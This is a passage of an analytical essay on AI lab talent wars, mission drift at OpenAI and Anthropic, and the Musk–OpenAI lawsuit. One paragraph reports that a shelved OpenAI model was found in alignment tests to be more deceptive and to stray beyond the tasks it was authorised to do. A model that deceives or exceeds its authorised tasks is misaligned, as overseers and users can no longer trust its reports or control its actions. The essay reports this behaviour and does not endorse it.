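Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, several of them for OpenAI. A recruit whose shares vest over four years or more loses most of the package by leaving in the first year, so a pure mercenary would have a strong reason to wait. Unless OpenAI made up the difference, those who returned may have given up a lot of money. People usually explain these departures as mercenaries following the next offer, but they could equally show the reverse.

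Startups also lost senior people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with a group of OpenAI colleagues. By the summer of 2026, four of its co-founders had left within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. Barret Zoph, another former Thinking Machines leader, also returned to OpenAI and then left again.

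Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* attributes this partly to founders selling shares early, which weakens their financial reason to stay. Broughman and Wansley expected such sales to help founders hold on longer. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on the founder's other options. Few founders in earlier booms could join a rival lab with similar goals and far more computing power.

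Google lost two of its best-known researchers that summer. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left for OpenAI. Google had spent more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the startup Character.AI. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was going to Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on predicting protein structures.

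Either man could have moved for the mission, but Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to list their shares, could offer a larger potential gain than companies already on the stock market. Some researchers also feared that AI would soon automate much of their work and end their bargaining power, which gave even devoted researchers a reason to secure the money before that happened.

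### Amodei's worry and Anthropic's interview

In July 2025 Amodei said that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", that this could not be bought, and that Meta's pay would attract the wrong people. About a year later Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that he was worried about recruits joining Anthropic for the money.

The report drew a lot of mockery online. Gergely Orosz, an engineer quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, made the most serious point. He argued that Anthropic should hardly be surprised if people come for the money, since it reportedly pays more than any other lab. He is right that the company helped create the problem, but that makes Amodei's worry more reasonable, because joining the highest bidder is little evidence of commitment. Anthropic could pay less, but it would risk losing able people who care about both the mission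 and the money.

Anthropic relies partly on interviews instead. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes a "culture interview" that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions are suggested but not fully scripted. Two former employees said the stock question was not part of the process in their time, though anonymous posts suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

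A candidate who wants the money can easily guess the right answer. One person wrote on the workplace site Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If that account is accurate, interviewers may sometimes penalise candour. Some applicants also pay thousands of dollars for coaching and practice interviews, which makes a rehearsed answer harder to spot. The interview can still be useful because recruits learn from it that the company might one day sacrifice the value of their shares, and a few who would hate that may decide not to join.

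### What it would mean to beat Meta

Altman did not say how to tell whether the missionaries had won. If the measure is retention, the early exits from Meta's lab somewhat support his claim, although OpenAI also lost people and paid a great deal to keep the rest.

Altman had predicted that Meta's approach would cause "very deep cultural problems". Gadget Review's *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg's Leadership* reports that ratings of Meta's culture on Blind have fallen 39 percent from their 2024 peak. But that peak came before the recruiting campaign, and employees had other complaints, including smaller raises and new software that monitored their work. The article also reports that Meta is making record profits.

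Profits and usage are both poor measures of the new lab. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, and it can put an assistant in front of a huge number of people regardless of how good its researchers are. In June 2025 Meta's product chief, Chris Cox, said that its assistant reached a billion people a month, but the separate app had only 450,000 daily users.

The quality of Meta's models would be a fairer test of the researchers, but it depends on more than their motives. Meta could build a leading model because of its data centres, or fall behind because of its managers. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Goldman in 2025 that the company had no leaders who were good at turning research into products, a weakness that would hamper missionaries and mercenaries alike. Share prices also complicate the comparison, because a lab that pulls ahead becomes more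 valuable, and its equity then helps keep people who might otherwise have left.

Many researchers have also worked for both OpenAI and Meta. About 40 percent of the 44 people on an early list of Meta's superintelligence staff had worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI has since hired some of Meta's recruits. Because the same researcher may work for both within a year, we can't learn much about missionaries and mercenaries from a contest between the companies.

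## The charge that AI companies' missions serve commercial ends

When Altman called OpenAI's staff missionaries, he assumed the company had a mission. Critics of the AI labs question this, making three different charges. The first is that the founders never believed in the mission and used it as cover. The second is that they believed in it but gave it up piece by piece as they needed money. The third is that the mission, even if entirely sincere, helps the company recruit staff and win public trust, and gives it a reason to race.

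To show that a company's mission was a pretence, a critic needs evidence of what the founders privately thought at the start. Showing that the company drifted from its mission requires a record of commitments it made and later dropped. The claim that the mission is commercially useful hardly depends on motives, and the evidence for it is how recruits, investors and governments respond.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

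OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), the money would become debt unless OpenAI restructured to let investors own shares with no limit on profits.

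It did so in October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's board, and OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan to end nonprofit control. Gioino's description of the foundation as giving up 74 percent of its control therefore confuses control with share ownership. Investors removed the limit on their profits but not the nonprofit's formal authority. Nobody can know how effective that authority is until the foundation uses it against the shareholders' wishes.

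OpenAI also reworded its mission. American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, notes that the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. In its first returns, OpenAI described its mission as building safe AI, sharing plans openly and working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2020 it had dropped the line about openness. Its return for 2024 lists only one aim, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

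Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, took the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that profit now ranked above safety. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI's charter used almost the same short wording in 2018. The removal of the phrase about financial return is better evidence of drift, since the phrase described a limit on the company that no longer applied. Ebrahim makes a stronger point when he says that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it.

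The exit agreements are harder to excuse. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision, but one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in court the next year accused him of lying about that. Many companies ask for similar promises, but they are harder to justify at a company that says it works for all of humanity, because they silence the people best placed to judge whether it does.

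### What the founders wrote in private

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing his fellow co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. The lawsuit made public parts of a journal that Brockman had kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company. In one entry he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

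Brockman said in a deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive, but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). At the trial, he said pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By then his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Local News Matters reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, got Brockman to agree that he had contributed no money for it, then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, which he had not.

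Brockman's answers fit Doerr's definition of a missionary, which allowed for an interest in money, but he had every reason to put his motives in that order whether or not it was true. The journal entry doesn't show that he wasn't a missionary. At OpenAI, pursuing the mission and pursuing the billion dollars mostly required the same work, so his choices are weak evidence of which mattered more to him.

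Other entries concern honesty. In November 2017 Musk wanted his co-founders to commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (B-corp here meant a for-profit company with a public purpose.) Musk's lawyers presented this as concealment. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts and argues that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. The extracts partly support this. They list three options in order of preference: a for-profit company with suitable controls, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start again. This suggests that the founders had not settled on a secret plan.

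But Brockman also wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says the founders never accepted Musk's terms or told him they had. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports instead that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Even if Roytburg is right, they could have misled Musk and still cared about the mission.

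Musk's own words complicate his case. According to call notes OpenAI published, in September 2017 he wanted to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that was still "essentially" philanthropic, and said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified Musk had sought both profit and control.

On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, so the court did not decide whether there had been a betrayal. The judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*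 (2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. It will probably depend on when a reasonable plaintiff should have noticed that OpenAI had changed, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

Even a ruling on the merits might not have answered the moral question, because a company can follow the rules for nonprofits and still drift far from its purpose. Sam Brunson, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue a charity for changing course, and that a nonprofit may own a profitable subsidiary. He found it hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless it had explicitly promised never to create such a subsidiary.

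### Whether the mission needed billions

OpenAI's main reply is that it could not have pursued the mission as a charity. It says its founders concluded in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars a year in computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk agreed, telling them that without billions they had no chance of success. According to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, still hoped that July that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough in total.

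The founders were right about the expense, and if anything underestimated it. That expense justifies raising capital, but it doesn't justify every use of shares. Brockman's stake, for example, brought in no money for computers. OpenAI can say that it needs equity to recruit people whom Google or Meta would pay millions. That is a good reason to give shares to new researchers, but a weaker reason to give them to a founder who was already committed.

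The argument also has no obvious limit, because if the mission requires OpenAI to be among the first to build the technology, almost anything that helps it compete serves the mission. Brockman pointed out in court that the foundation's stake is now worth as much as $200 billion, which makes it one of the best-funded charities in the world. The foundation could do a great deal of good with that money, and the company cites work on public health and Alzheimer's disease. But OpenAI set out to make sure that AI itself went well, and a large charitable fund would not make up for failing at that.

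### Karen Hao's argument

The journalist Karen Hao makes the best-known case that the mission is useful to OpenAI whether or not anyone believes it. In *Empire of AI* (2025) she compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour in the name of civilisation and progress. She argues that OpenAI's mission draws talented people to a grand project, attracts capital and helps the company get past regulation and dissent. Because "AGI" and "benefit" have no fixed meaning, its leaders can reinterpret the mission to suit whatever they want to do next.

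Hao draws on a blog post Altman wrote in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. In it, Altman repeated a saying that the most successful people create religions, and added that the best founders set out to build something like a religion and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. The post shows that Altman understood early what a mission can do for a company, but not that he planned to fake one. Doerr had been telling founders much the same about missions since 2000.

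Sutskever was more direct in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI later published. He expected OpenAI to become less open as AI improved, but thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". So at least one founder valued OpenAI's public commitment to openness partly because it would help recruit staff. Hospitals and aid charities also recruit people through their purpose, so this isn't damning in itself.

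Hao's point about vagueness is the most damaging, because a mission that no decision could violate can't restrain anyone. OpenAI's profit caps were a real restraint because outsiders could tell whether the company had kept them, which is much harder to do with an aim to benefit all of humanity.

### Anthropic's promises and its critics

Anthropic began as a protest against this kind of drift. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), though personal conflicts played a part. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, a promise that outsiders could check.

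In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023 and could have foreseen the problem. The founders may have expected governments or other labs to follow. Either way, the company dropped a specific commitment because of competition, as those who accuse it of drift would expect.

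Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The center accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close. Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

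Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and so pushes others to compete on safety. If this works, commercial success helps the mission succeed, and the share listing is consistent with that mission. But it works only if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because others would not stop, and so in effect conceded that they had not copied that precaution.

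The founders' promises to give their money away are more relevant to the charge of pretence than to the charge of drift. Mills reports that Dario Amodei, who is on course to become one of the world's richest people, has repeatedly pledged to donate 80 percent of his wealth. Amodei has written that his co-founders made the same pledge. If they keep it, personal greed explains their conduct less well. But someone who plans to give away a fortune still has a reason to want a larger one, and the pledge doesn't weaken a founder's wish to win.

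### Choices that cost money

Anthropic's interviewers may ask candidates to imagine giving up the value of their shares, but a real sacrifice is better evidence of commitment to the mission. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, because of safety concerns.

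Mills raises the objection that neither choice clearly reduced revenue. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app rose to first place in the US app store. A reputation for principle can attract customers and recruits, so a purely commercial company might have made the same choice.

Whether the refusal was sincere, though, depends on what Anthropic expected at the time, not on how things turned out. Suppose it expected to lose $200 million and saw a one-in-ten chance that the publicity would bring in $1 billion. Refusing would then cost it $100 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would have signed. If it thought the chance was one in two, refusing would have been good business. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic's executives expected. The jump in downloads would have been hard to predict, which makes commercial calculation a less convincing explanation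 for the refusal than for the limits on Mythos, since a company preparing to list its shares has strong selfish reasons to avoid a disaster caused by its own model.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Customers don't want an agent like that either, so safety and product quality both favoured a delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the commercial cost was probably modest, though a month is a long time in this market.

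A sacrifice that lasted for years, brought no publicity and helped a competitor would be much stronger evidence. The abandoned commitment to pause could have required such a sacrifice.

### Whether committed staff restrain executives

Employees who believe in the mission might hold executives to it if the executives start to abandon it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several cases from that year. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon, and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns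 while still working there.

These researchers have influence because rivals are eager to hire them. The bidding that Altman blamed on mercenaries therefore also gives missionaries leverage, because they can threaten to leave without risking much. That threat would be much weaker from a researcher who believed that only one lab could be trusted with the technology.

The effect of the pressure is less clear. OpenAI told Curi that its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies had a commercial reason to help write it. OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which may have been justified but could still make others more cautious.

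Staff pressure can also work against a board that is trying to enforce the mission. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Some senior colleagues had complained about his honesty and his handling of safety. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within five days. The employees' letter objected to the board telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, though that position was defensible for directors of a charity.

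The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Some may have signed to protect the sale, while others may have thought that the board had acted badly or that the mission depended on OpenAI's survival.

### Sincere missionaries with a mistaken mission

Sincere people can be dangerous if their mission is mistaken, but all three charges treat sincerity as reassuring, or at least harmless. During the 2017 call with Musk, Sutskever suggested that OpenAI's mission could be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI". That wording assumes that building the technology makes catastrophe less likely. If building it makes catastrophe more likely, a more devoted staff increases the danger.

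In Besley and Ghatak's model, a shared mission makes success more likely, but nothing ensures that the success is good for anyone else. When the satellite company Teledesic failed, despite having people who believed in its mission, its investors bore most of the losses. A serious mistake at an AI lab, however, could harm people who never chose to take the risk.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He was not accusing its staff of greed. A believer who thinks someone worse will otherwise build the technology first has a reason to continue even at a loss, when lawsuits or a better offer might lead a mercenary to stop.

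But believers can change their minds, as Coxon did, and replacing them with mercenaries wouldn't end the race between companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Musk that the economic value of artificial general intelligence gives companies enormous incentives to be first, and that safety may come second. When a lawyer asked, he agreed that this would apply to Musk too if Tesla were building it. Researchers interviewed in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) also blamed the race for leaving safety behind. Missionaries and mercenaries can both get the risks wrong, and both may own shares that make the error harder to admit. An independent auditor of the kind the California bill proposed wouldn't need to share a lab's beliefs or profit from its success.
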